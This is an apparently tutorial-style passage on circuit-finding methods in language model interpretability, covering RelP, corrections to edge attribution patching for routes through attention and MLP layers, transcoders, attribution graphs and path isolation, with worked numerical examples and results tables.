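Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped, in eight models. They compared the estimated effects of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs with those from exact patching. The table gives the correlations for five of the models, with attribution patching before the slash and RelP after it.

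| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, the exception being attention in GPT-2 small. The abstract highlights the largest improvement, from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large. But for MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching already reached 0.910. RelP was much less accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so its results in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

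These correlations come from one task, and a few large effects can dominate them. In GPT-2 small, for example, attribution patching was particularly unreliable for the MLP in layer 0, which acts as an extension of the embedding. The gains for attention were mostly small. Jafari and colleagues did not use relevance propagation's rule of treating attention weights as constants, so their version of RelP still relies on the ordinary gradient of the softmax, which is close to zero when attention is saturated.

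In a separate test with SAE features in Pythia-70M, RelP used a single backward pass and found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

Li and Subramani also used RelP in their 2026 circuit study, but computed the coefficients on the corrupted input, so their scores estimate the effects of denoising rather than noising. This choice can change approximate scores even when noising and denoising have effects of the same size. For example, if m = min(a, 1), and a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, both operations change m by 1. The plain gradient gives an estimate of 0 when computed on the clean input and 3 when computed on the corrupted input.

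## Correcting residual-stream edges for paths through attention and MLP layers (2024)

Edge attribution patching needs a correction when the residual stream has its own nodes, as it does in a graph of SAE features. A feature in the stream entering a layer can then influence a feature in the stream leaving that layer along the residual sum, through attention, or through the MLP. A graph of heads and MLP layers has no nodes in the stream, so it needs no correction.

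Backpropagating from the later feature to the earlier one gives a total derivative, which sums the contributions of all these routes. But the features in the attention and MLP outputs are also nodes, with their own edges from the earlier stream and to the later one. Scoring the edge between the two streams with the total derivative would count the routes through attention and the MLP twice, once in this edge and once in the edges along those routes.

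Double counting can change which edges end up in a circuit. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, as in "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues keep only nodes that score above 0.1 and edges that score above 0.01. A stream-to-stream edge with a direct effect of 0.004 falls below the edge threshold, but it would pass if its score also included 0.010 from routes through the MLP.

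### Edges to and from attention and MLP nodes

In an appendix to their 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues divide edges into two cases. Case (a) covers edges from the residual stream entering a layer to that layer's attention and MLP nodes, and from those nodes to the stream leaving the layer. Case (b) covers edges from the stream entering a layer directly to the stream leaving it. In the appendix, "layer 3 residual stream" means the stream entering layer 3, but in the paper's tables of SAE quality it means the stream leaving layer 3.

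For an edge from u to d in case (a), the estimate is

IE(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

with both derivatives taken on the clean input. Suppose u is a plural feature in the stream, and patching raises it by 4. If each unit of u raises an MLP feature d by 0.25, then d rises by 1. If each unit of d raises the metric by 0.6, the edge scores 0.6.

This product approximates the exact edge intervention, which sets d to the value it would take if only u had changed. The preprint's formula for that intervention omits the subtraction of m(x_clean). In the version published at ICLR 2025, Marks and colleagues drop the formula and define the edge's weight as the effect on the metric.

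A single product is enough in case (a) because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no other node lies between the stream entering the layer and either one's output, or between that output and the next stream.

### Edges from one stream to the next

In case (b), attention and MLP nodes do lie between u and d. Marks and colleagues start from the total derivative and subtract the part that passes through each of these nodes:

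IE(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · (∇_u d − Σ_n ∇_n d · ∇_u n) · (u_patch − u_clean)

The sum runs over the intermediate nodes n. For each node, ∇_u n measures how n changes with u and ∇_n d measures how d changes with n, so their product is the derivative along the path through n. When the nodes are vectors, as SAE errors are, each derivative is a Jacobian matrix with one entry for every pair of coordinates. The correction then subtracts products of Jacobians.

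A block with one number at each site shows the arithmetic. Let

A = 0.5u

M = 2u

d = u + A + M

where A and M stand for the attention and MLP outputs. Suppose each unit of d raises the metric by 0.4, patching lowers u by 1, and u affects the output only through d. Since d equals 3.5u, the total derivative is 3.5.

| Route from u to d | Derivative | Effect on m |
|---|---|---|
| Along the residual stream | 1 | −0.4 |
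| Through A | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Through M | 2 | −0.8 |
| All routes together | 3.5 | −1.4 |

Without the correction, the edge from u to d scores −1.4. Subtracting the routes through A and M leaves −0.4.

To check the correction, we can compare the node score of u, which is −1.4 under attribution patching, with the sum of its outgoing edge scores. The two should be equal. The edge from u to A scores −0.2, the edge from u to M scores −0.8, and the corrected edge from u to d scores −0.4, so the sum is −1.4. With the uncorrected edge, the sum would be −2.4, because the combined effect of the routes through A and M (−1.0) would be counted twice.

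This check assumes that nodes and edges use the same gradients. Marks and colleagues score nodes with integrated gradients, but their printed formula for edges uses the gradient at the clean value. In the earlier example of min(a, 1), with a clean value of 3 and a patch value of 0, integrated gradients gave the node a score of −1.2. The gradient at the clean value is 0, so the edge from that node to the output would score 0. Such a node could be included in a circuit without any outgoing edge.

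The correction is needed only because A and M are nodes in the graph. In a graph of stream features alone, −1.4 would be the right score for the edge, since no other edge could represent the routes through attention and the MLP. David Udell built such graphs for GPT-2 small in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*. He set one stream feature at a time to zero, recorded how every feature in the next layer's stream changed, and kept the largest effects as edges.

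For the prompt "Copyright (C", the graphs contained chains of features with similar meanings in successive layers. One chain seemed to represent being inside parentheses. Udell tested this chain on a different prompt, about the Lisp programming language, after which GPT-2 small gave a closing parenthesis a probability of 42.2%. Removing the chain's features eliminated almost all of this probability, while removing a control feature from each of the same layers lowered it by 3.0 percentage points.

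Udell describes such features as propagating through the model. The test supports the claim that these features matter for the prediction, but total effects cannot show how a feature gets from one layer to the next. It could stay in the residual stream, or the MLP could read it and write a similar feature back. In the worked example, −0.4 of the total effect of −1.4 comes from u staying in the stream, and the other −1.0 comes from attention and the MLP responding to u.

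### What remains after the subtraction

The remaining effect comes from the skip connection, the part of a block that carries its input forward unchanged so that the layers can add to it. A parallel block computes

x_next = x + A(x) + M(x)

where x is the whole stream vector. The derivative of x_next with respect to x is

I + J_A + J_M

where I is the identity matrix and J_A and J_M are the Jacobians of the attention and MLP outputs. Subtracting J_A and J_M leaves I. This is true however nonlinear attention and the MLP are, because derivatives at a single point add exactly. The normalisation before each layer makes no difference either, since it only affects what attention and the MLP read.

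For a pair of features, the skip connection reduces to one number. Adding one unit of feature u adds its direction v_u to the stream. The SAE for the next stream computes the activation of feature d by multiplying the stream by a vector w_d, called an encoder row, adding a constant, and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. While d is active, its direct derivative with respect to u is therefore

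w_d · v_u

and while d is inactive, the derivative is zero. The value of 1 in the worked example corresponds to a pair of features for which this product is 1. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use a different function, the JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so the same formula applies when d is active.

The product w_d · v_u depends only on the trained SAEs, so a researcher could calculate it before running the model on any text. The input affects the direct edge by determining whether d is active, how much u changes, and how strongly the metric responds to d. A large product means that d responds to u's direction in the stream directly, without going through attention or the MLP, as one would expect if the two features represent the same thing in neighbouring layers.

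Unrelated features will also have small direct edges. Each site in Pythia-70M has far more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. On average, 59 features are active on a token in the stream after layer 0 and 54 in the stream after layer 1, which makes about 3,200 pairs per token. Many of these pairs will have a nonzero product, and the edge threshold has to remove the resulting small edges.

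The skip connection never moves information between token positions. In "The girls that the teacher sees", a feature in the stream at "girls" therefore cannot have a direct edge to a stream feature at "sees". Only attention can link the two positions, and in the Pythia circuit for these sentences, Marks and colleagues found that attention carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word of the clause. When the graph keeps positions separate, a convenient test of an implementation is to check for stream-to-stream edges between different positions after the correction. If any are nonzero, the sum has missed or miscounted some route.

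The remainder is the skip connection alone only if the sum includes every feature and error at the attention and MLP sites. Suppose the derivative of 2 through M in the example consists of 1.4 through MLP features that pass the node threshold, 0.4 through weaker features and 0.2 through the SAE error. If a researcher subtracts only the 1.4 and the 0.5 through A, the remaining derivative is 1.6 and the edge's score is −0.64 instead of −0.4. The extra −0.24 passes through the MLP but would look like part of a direct connection in the graph.

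Marks and colleagues sum over the intermediate nodes between u and d, but neither version of the appendix specifies whether the sum includes nodes below the threshold. The preprint describes the goal as the effect "not already explained" by routes made of case (a) edges, which could be read as a reason to subtract only the routes that stay in the circuit. The stream-to-stream edge would then include every effect the other edges leave out. This would keep the total effect correct, but the edge would lose its simple interpretation as w_d · v_u and would change whenever the researcher changed the node threshold. Including all nodes avoids both problems but leaves the effect of the discarded nodes out of the circuit.

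### Sequential blocks

The preprint's formula is correct for Pythia, but applying it to a model with sequential blocks can give the wrong answer. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. The corresponding small example is

A = 0.5u

M = 2(u + A)

d = u + A + M

The MLP now responds to A as well as u, which creates a fourth route from u to d.

| Route from u to d | Derivative |
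|---|---|
| Along the residual stream | 1 |
| Through A only | 0.5 |
| Through M only | 2 |
| Through A, then M | 1 |
| All routes together | 4.5 |

Suppose a researcher uses total derivatives throughout the correction, as one can safely do in Pythia. The total derivative of A with respect to u is 0.5. The total derivative of d with respect to A is 3, because A adds 1 directly and another 2 through M. For the MLP, M responds to u with a total derivative of 3, and d responds to M with a derivative of 1. The correction then gives

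4.5 − (3 × 0.5) − (1 × 3) = 0

although the derivative of the skip connection is 1. The subtraction for A removed the route through A and then M, and so did the subtraction for M. Because the correction removes this route twice, the remainder is too small by 1.

In matrix form, the total derivative of a sequential block is

I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A

where J_M is now the Jacobian of the MLP with respect to the stream it reads. Subtracting the products of total derivatives leaves I − J_M J_A. If attention and the MLP respond strongly, the error can exceed the skip connection and reverse the sign of the edge. With A = u in the example, the remainder would be 1 − 2 = −1.

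Checking whether the edges add up may not reveal the mistake. The table below uses the same metric gradient of 0.4 and the same change of −1 in u. The middle column leaves out the edge from A to M, as a graph designed for Pythia would.

| Edge | Total derivatives, no edge from A to M | Direct derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| u → A | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| u → M | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| u → d | 0 | −0.4 |
| A → M | none | −0.4 |
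| A → d | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| M → d | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In both columns, the edges leaving u add up to −1.8, which is its node score, and the edges entering d also add up to −1.8. The sums for A and M are correct as well. The totals don't depend on how the effects are divided among the edges, because any effect the correction subtracts from the edge between the streams is already present in the other edges. Here, the method based on total derivatives would omit a real direct connection and exaggerate two others.

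Replacing one total derivative with a direct derivative solves the problem. If u can affect M only by the direct route, with A held at its clean value, the derivative of M with respect to u is 2 and the correction becomes

4.5 − (3 × 0.5) − (1 × 2) = 1

The researcher could instead use the direct derivative from A to d, which is 1, and keep the total derivative from u to M. Using direct derivatives for both would leave 4.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2, because neither subtraction would remove the route through A and M.

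Udell and collaborators later reproduced Marks and colleagues' method in GPT-2 small, whose blocks are sequential. They corrected for double counting by listing the other routes between each pair of sites. Their list gives the following results for the example when every product uses direct derivatives.

| Edge | Routes to subtract | Calculation | Direct derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream to attention | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
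| Attention to MLP | None | 2 | 2 |
| MLP to next stream | None | 1 | 1 |
| Stream to MLP | Through attention | 3 − 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| Attention to next stream | Through the MLP | 3 − 2 × 1 | 1 |
| Stream to next stream | Through attention, through the MLP, and through both | 4.5 − 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 1 | 1 |

In a sequential block, two kinds of edge that the preprint puts in case (a) therefore also need a correction. The last row has to be calculated after the rows above it, because it uses their direct derivatives.

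The ICLR version of the paper adds circuits for Gemma-2-2B, whose blocks are sequential. Marks and colleagues replace cases (a) and (b) with a single formula for all edges, rather than adding a separate rule for sequential blocks. The formula holds every node between u and d constant, so there is nothing to subtract.

The Gemma SAEs are also placed at different points from the Pythia ones. Each MLP SAE decomposes the MLP's output after the final normalisation, so a feature's direction goes into the residual stream unchanged. Each attention SAE decomposes the heads' results before the output matrix, so a feature must pass through that matrix and a normalisation before it reaches the stream. Even with the MLP held constant, an attention feature's effect on the next residual stream varies with the text and is not simply the product of an encoder row and a feature direction.

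### Computing gradients through an SAE

All of these formulas need derivatives with respect to SAE features, which are not part of the original model, so Marks and colleagues insert the features during the forward pass. At each site, they use the SAE to calculate the features and the error from the activation x, then replace x with the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and the error ε. This leaves the activation's value unchanged, but automatic differentiation can now compute separate gradients for the features and the error.

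The obvious way of doing this gives every feature a gradient of zero. To see why, suppose x is a single number with the value 10, the SAE has one feature, f = 0.8x, and the reconstruction equals f. Then f is 8 and the error is 2. Suppose also that m = 3x in the rest of the model, so one extra unit of f should raise m by 3. If the software calculates the error as x − f, the replacement value is

f + (x − f)

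When f rises by 1, the error falls by 1, and the software finds that f has no effect.

Marks and colleagues therefore use a stop gradient, which treats the error as a constant during the backward pass. This gives f the correct gradient of 3, but gradients can now reach earlier layers only through f. Since f changes by 0.8 for each unit of x, the gradient at x is 2.4 instead of 3, which leaves out the 0.6 from the path through the error.

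They correct this with a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient from just after the SAE to just before it. Earlier layers then receive the same gradient as in the original model.

| Treatment during the backward pass | Gradient for f | Gradient reaching x |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 3 |
| Error held constant | 3 | 2.4 |
| Error held constant, gradient copied to x | 3 | 3 |

For the node scores, a researcher could get the same result without inserting the SAE at all. The chain rule gives

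∇_f m = ∇_x m · v_f and ∇_ε m = ∇_x m

so it is enough to run the original model, calculate the gradient at x, and multiply it by each feature's direction v_f. Marks and colleagues mention this alternative but did not use it.

Edges into an error node can't be computed with the stop gradient in place, because it treats the error as a constant. In the example, the error rises by 0.2 for each unit of x, and the edge into the error has to use this derivative. The correction for stream-to-stream edges also has to include errors. If x were an MLP output, the route through f would account for 2.4 of the gradient and the route through the error for 0.6, so leaving out the error would wrongly assign that 0.6 to the skip connection.

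Error nodes also threaten to make edges expensive to compute, because each error is a vector. A backward pass starts from a single number, so calculating the full Jacobian from u to an error d would take one pass for each coordinate of d, or 512 passes in Pythia-70M. The edge score does not need the full Jacobian, only its product with g = ∇_d m. If g is constant, then

g · ∇_u d = ∇_u (g · d)

The right-hand side is the gradient of a single number, g · d, so one backward pass is enough. For example, let d = (u², 3u), with u = 2 and g = (0.5, −1). The Jacobian is (4, 3), and multiplying it by g gives 2 − 3 = −1. Computing g · d first gives 0.5u² − 3u, and its derivative, u − 3, is also −1 at u = 2.

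One backward pass calculates g, and a second calculates the gradient of g · d with respect to every upstream node at once. The second pass therefore covers all edges into d for which the total derivative is correct. It has to treat g as a constant, because g also depends on the activations and differentiating it would add an unwanted term.

According to the preprint, a similar method works for the correction. A researcher can backpropagate g · d to the intermediate nodes and use each node's gradient as its weight. The researcher then holds these weights constant, adds up the nodes multiplied by their weights, and backpropagates that sum to u. This gives the whole correction for d, summed over all intermediate nodes, without storing any of the Jacobians.

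### Finite changes

Subtracting routes is exact for derivatives at one point, but patching changes activations by finite amounts. In the parallel example every step was linear, so the distinction made no difference. Now suppose the feature d only becomes active when its input exceeds 3:

d = ReLU(u + A + M − 3)

with A = 0.5u and M = 2u as before. On the clean input, u is 1, the three terms add up to 3.5, and d is 0.5. On the patch input, u and d are both 0.

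| Terms given their patch values | Sum of the three terms | d | Change in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u only, along the skip connection | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A only | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| M only | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each route can switch off the feature on its own, so each has the same effect as all of them together. Subtracting the measured effects of A and M from the total effect measured by patching would give −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the skip connection, but its actual effect is −0.5. With a metric gradient of 0.4, the edge would score 0.2, while the exact edge intervention gives −0.2. The correction with derivatives gives −0.4, which has the right sign but is twice the correct size, because the gradient doesn't reflect that d can't fall below zero.

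*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* includes a spot check of how linear these relationships are. Udell multiplied one feature in the layer 3 stream by a range of factors, instead of only setting it to zero, and measured one feature in the layer 4 stream. The response was almost linear, with a single discontinuity, so a straight line would have been a good approximation for most changes in the layer 3 feature. However, the check covered only one pair of features.

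Features that are inactive on the clean input cause a more systematic error. The plural-noun feature from the earlier table has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and its node score of 2.0 was among the highest in the table. Suppose an earlier stream feature u also rises from 0 to 4, that w_d · v_u is 0.9, and that the plural-noun feature's input to the ReLU on "The teacher" is −0.5. Patching u along the direct edge raises this input by 3.6, from −0.5 to 3.1, which activates the feature. With a metric gradient of 0.5, the exact effect of the edge is 1.55. But the estimated effect is 0, because the ReLU's slope is 0 on the clean input.

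The same is true of every edge into that feature, including those from attention and the MLP, since they all pass through the same ReLU. The circuit would then contain an important node with no incoming edges. Its outgoing edges are unaffected, because their scores are computed with the feature's activation as a variable that the researcher sets. If "The teachers" is the clean input instead, the feature is active and its incoming edges get nonzero scores. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, these edges would therefore still get nonzero scores, but averaging over the pairs would roughly halve them and could push some below the threshold. If an important node has no incoming edges, a researcher can swap the two inputs or patch the candidate edges exactly.

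## Measuring direct edges without subtraction (from 2024)

Subtracting indirect routes gives the right answer only if researchers list every route and use the correct derivative for each. They can instead block the other routes before measuring, so that only the direct edge contributes. But anything they block or hold fixed can't respond as it would in the original model.

### Transcoders

MLP layers are the main obstacle, because the derivative between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it runs through thousands of neurons whose slopes depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching it on one text may show that it activates a later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would also activate that later feature on another text.

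They replaced the MLP with a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Each feature i has an encoder vector enc_i, a row of W_enc that determines its activation z_i. It also has a decoder vector dec_i, a column of W_dec that the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to z_i. Training works as for an SAE, except that the error is the difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output.

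At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

z_i × (dec_i · enc_j)

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, as it does for the skip-connection edges between SAE features. If z_i is 4 and the dot product is 0.3, feature i adds 1.2 to the input of feature j's ReLU. Here, though, no subtraction is needed, because any path through an intervening MLP goes through that layer's transcoder features, which have their own edges.

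For a route through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues treat the head's attention weight as fixed and multiply it by the effect of the head's value and output matrices on feature j.

To test whether such edges are informative, they tried to identify features in GPT-2 small without seeing any text that activated them. For one feature in layer 8, the edges led back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by looking at the texts that activated it.

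They also replaced one MLP in the Greater-Than circuit with a transcoder and kept only its most variable features. With fewer than 24 features, the model did better than with the same number of the MLP's neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, and even the whole transcoder didn't match the original model.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole models in *Circuit Tracing*. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

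For each prompt, they build a "local replacement model". They run the original model and store its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs. They then replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus a constant error term, so that the sum equals the true output, and keep the attention weights and scales at their stored values. The resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the features' activation function.

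The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ dec_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · enc_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, and dec_s,ℓ is the vector s writes at layer ℓ. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. J_ℓ is the Jacobian from the residual stream where s writes at layer ℓ to the residual stream where t reads, with the gradient stopped at the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales. It therefore includes routes along the residual stream and through the value and output matrices of attention heads, but not routes through other MLPs.

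To compute every edge into t in one backward pass, the researcher starts the pass from enc_t and multiplies the gradient that arrives at each earlier layer by the decoder vectors there. These edges add up to t's input before the activation function, so comparing their sum with that input is a simple check of the code.

Unlike the edge scores in earlier sections, an edge in an attribution graph uses a single prompt, so it measures the effect of the source's entire activation rather than a change between two inputs. It also measures the effect on the target's activation instead of on the metric m.

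In *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source implementation for models with up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) call these direct effects exact. They are exact in the frozen model, but this doesn't establish how well they describe the original model.

### Adding up the paths

A feature with no direct edge to the output can still matter through other features. To recover its total effect, let W contain the derivative along each direct edge, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of W² add up all routes of two edges, those of W³ all routes of three, and so on. Since the graph has no cycles, the series ends, and its sum is

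W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

In the earlier example, a = x, b = 3a + x and m = 2a + b. With the nodes in the order a, b, m, the rows of W are (0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and the rows of the inverse of I − W are (1, 0, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 1). The entry from a to m is 5, with 2 from the direct edge and 3 from the route through b. Lowering a by 1 therefore lowers m by 5, which matches a's indirect effect.

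Ameisen and colleagues apply the same formula to edges after multiplying them by activations and normalising them. To normalise an edge, they divide its absolute value by the total for all edges into the same target. On the clean input, b receives 3 from a and 1 from x, while m receives 2 from a and 4 from b.

| Route | Derivative | Normalised strength |
|---|---|---|
| a → b | 3 | 3/4 |
| a → m | 2 | 1/3 |
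| b → m | 1 | 2/3 |
| a → b → m | 3 | 1/2 |
| a to m, all routes | 5 | 5/6 |

The influence of a on m is 5/6. Setting a to zero reduces m by the same fraction, from 6 to 1.

The two numbers agree only because every edge is positive. If m = b − 3a, the clean value of m is 1. Setting a to zero lowers b from 4 to 1 and leaves m at 1, so a has no effect. Yet its influence is 6/7, with 3/7 through the direct edge and 3/7 through b. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but a's influence would still be 3/4. Influence therefore measures the strength of the paths through a node, but can't show whether their effects cancel.

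They use these scores, weighted by the probability of each output token, to prune the graph. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Their pseudocode stores targets as rows but then multiplies the influence matrix by the output weights without transposing it, which would give every node a score of zero. Anyone copying it would need to check the matrix's orientation.

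The scores were tested by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Influence best predicted the change in the model's output, followed by direct edges and then activation size. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72.

However, the ablations also kept the attention weights frozen. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention is then almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the test use the same fixed weights. The correlation is therefore mainly evidence about longer routes, and gives no evidence that the edges would remain if attention could change.

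### Direct and total edges between neurons

A researcher can also block intermediate MLPs without training a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as nodes and calculated the edges with RelP, which replaces ordinary gradients with relevance rules:

RelP(s → t) = v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s

Here v_s and v_t are the activations of the two neurons, and the derivative comes from the modified backward pass. The version of RelP described earlier keeps the ordinary gradient of the attention softmax, but Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant.

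The score is a total effect if gradients can pass through the MLPs between s and t, and a direct effect if those MLPs have stop gradients. In the small example, the derivative from a to m is 5 if gradients can pass through b and 2 if they can't. In a graph that also has edges through b, only the direct score avoids double counting.

Arora and colleagues then convert each edge into a share of the output:

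flow(s → t) = RelP(s → t) / v_t × RelP(t)

where RelP(t) is the target neuron's own score. In the example, a supplies 3 of b's activation of 4, and b contributes 4 to m, so the flow from a to b is 3/4 × 4 = 3. This equals the size of the exact edge score found earlier by patching.

The experiment compared three ways of scoring edges on subject-verb agreement: RelP with stop gradients on the intermediate MLPs, RelP without them, and integrated gradients with ten steps. It started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per example, and kept the largest edges. It removed a neuron from the circuit once the neuron had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

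The result was evaluated on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average value, so a lower score is better.

| Edge score | Effect measured | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP with stop gradients | Direct | Over 80% with about 100,000 edges | Described as "high", no number stated |
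| RelP without stop gradients | Total | Plotted only, worse trade-off | Plotted only, worse trade-off |
| Integrated gradients | Not restricted to direct routes | Plotted only, worse trade-off | Plotted only, worse trade-off |

"High" completeness presumably means a good result, although under their definition a good score is close to zero. They also describe the 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates. 100,000 is 10% of the million ordered pairs among 1,000 neurons, but half of those pairs run in the wrong direction, so it is 20% of the 500,000 that remain.

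The two versions of RelP differ only in the stop gradients, so the comparison is good evidence that blocking intermediate MLPs improves the circuits, but weaker evidence about individual edges. As Arora and colleagues describe the test, it ablates neurons rather than connections, so an edge can affect the result only by keeping a neuron in the circuit. An edge with the wrong weight would not hurt the result if both its neurons belonged in the circuit anyway.

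### Isolating one path

An edge score measured on the output still combines several paths, because a change in the target spreads to everything after it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path from the embeddings to the output. IPE stands for "isolating path effects". For a path that starts at a and continues through b, they calculate

Δ_a = f_a(x_patch) − f_a(x_clean)

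Δ_b = f_b(s_b + Δ_a) − f_b(s_b)

where f_a and f_b are the functions the two nodes compute and s_b is b's input in the clean run. They pass Δ_b only to the next node on the path and repeat the calculation there, while all other nodes keep their clean values. The last change goes into the final residual stream, from which they calculate the logits. To ablate the path instead of patching it, they start with Δ_a = −f_a(x_clean).

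This corresponds to the path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with only one path given the other input. In the small example, the path x → a → b → m has an effect of −3, x → a → m has −2, and x → b → m has −1. These add up to the total effect of −6, although path effects, like edge scores, need not add up in a nonlinear model. The edge from x to a scored −5 because it combined the effects of the first two paths.

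There are far too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output. They extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold, assuming that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when paths cancel. If two paths with effects of 5 and −5 share their final edges, the shared part can have an effect of zero, and the search would miss both.

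On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues also submitted it to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods of finding circuits. The table gives the benchmark's two scores on IOI, a performance ratio (higher is better) and the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's (lower is better).

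| Method, with paired inputs | GPT-2 small, ratio / distance | Qwen2.5, ratio / distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 |
| IPE | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 |
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 |

IPE did about as well as exact edge patching in GPT-2 small but only slightly better than random edges in Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model. The benchmark also can't show whether isolating paths is useful in itself, because it accepts only edge scores. They had to score each edge by summing the scores of all paths through it, which merges the paths again.

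### Finding the heads behind an edge

An edge between two token positions in an attribution graph can combine routes through dozens of attention heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, calculate the share of one head by measuring the edge twice:

share(h) = edge − edge with h blocked

To block head h, they add a stop gradient there, which leaves only the paths that avoid it. This requires subtraction again, but the researcher doesn't have to list individual paths.

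But the shares can overlap. Suppose an edge has a weight of 1, with 0.5 passing only through head 1, 0.3 only through head 2, and 0.2 through both in turn. Blocking head 1 removes 0.7 and blocking head 2 removes 0.5, so the shares add up to 1.2 because the 0.2 is counted twice. As with node scores, each share correctly measures the effect of removing one component, but the shares don't split the edge into separate parts.

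Draye and colleagues made the calculation easier by changing the model. They trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on the number of attention connections, until an average of only 0.22% were active. The model's prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. Skipping the inactive connections, whose share is exactly zero, cut the time for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

Across ten graphs, it took 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, to account for 90% of the attribution than it did in the original GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

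Because there were so few heads, Draye and colleagues could also trace why those heads attended to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys most, and features for the quoted text's punctuation most influenced the queries. This explanation applies to the retrained model, and GPT-2 may have reached the same answer differently before the extra training.

### What each method gives up

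The methods avoid different errors, so the best choice depends on which part of the model a researcher can afford to hold still.

| Method | Can attention weights respond? | Does it replace the MLPs? | Main computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | No | Yes | Training transcoders, then one backward pass per target |
| RelP edges with stop gradients | No | No | Serial backward passes between neurons |
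| IPE | Yes, along the chosen path | No | Searching a very large number of paths |
| Shares of an edge | No | Yes | A further calculation for each component |

Frozen attention matters most when the model's main task is to find the right word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with an induction head. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem, since the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" but not how it recognised the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

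IPE can measure such changes because it reruns each node on the path with its new input. It does not use a straight-line estimate either, but it misses effects that appear only when several paths change together, because it changes one path at a time.

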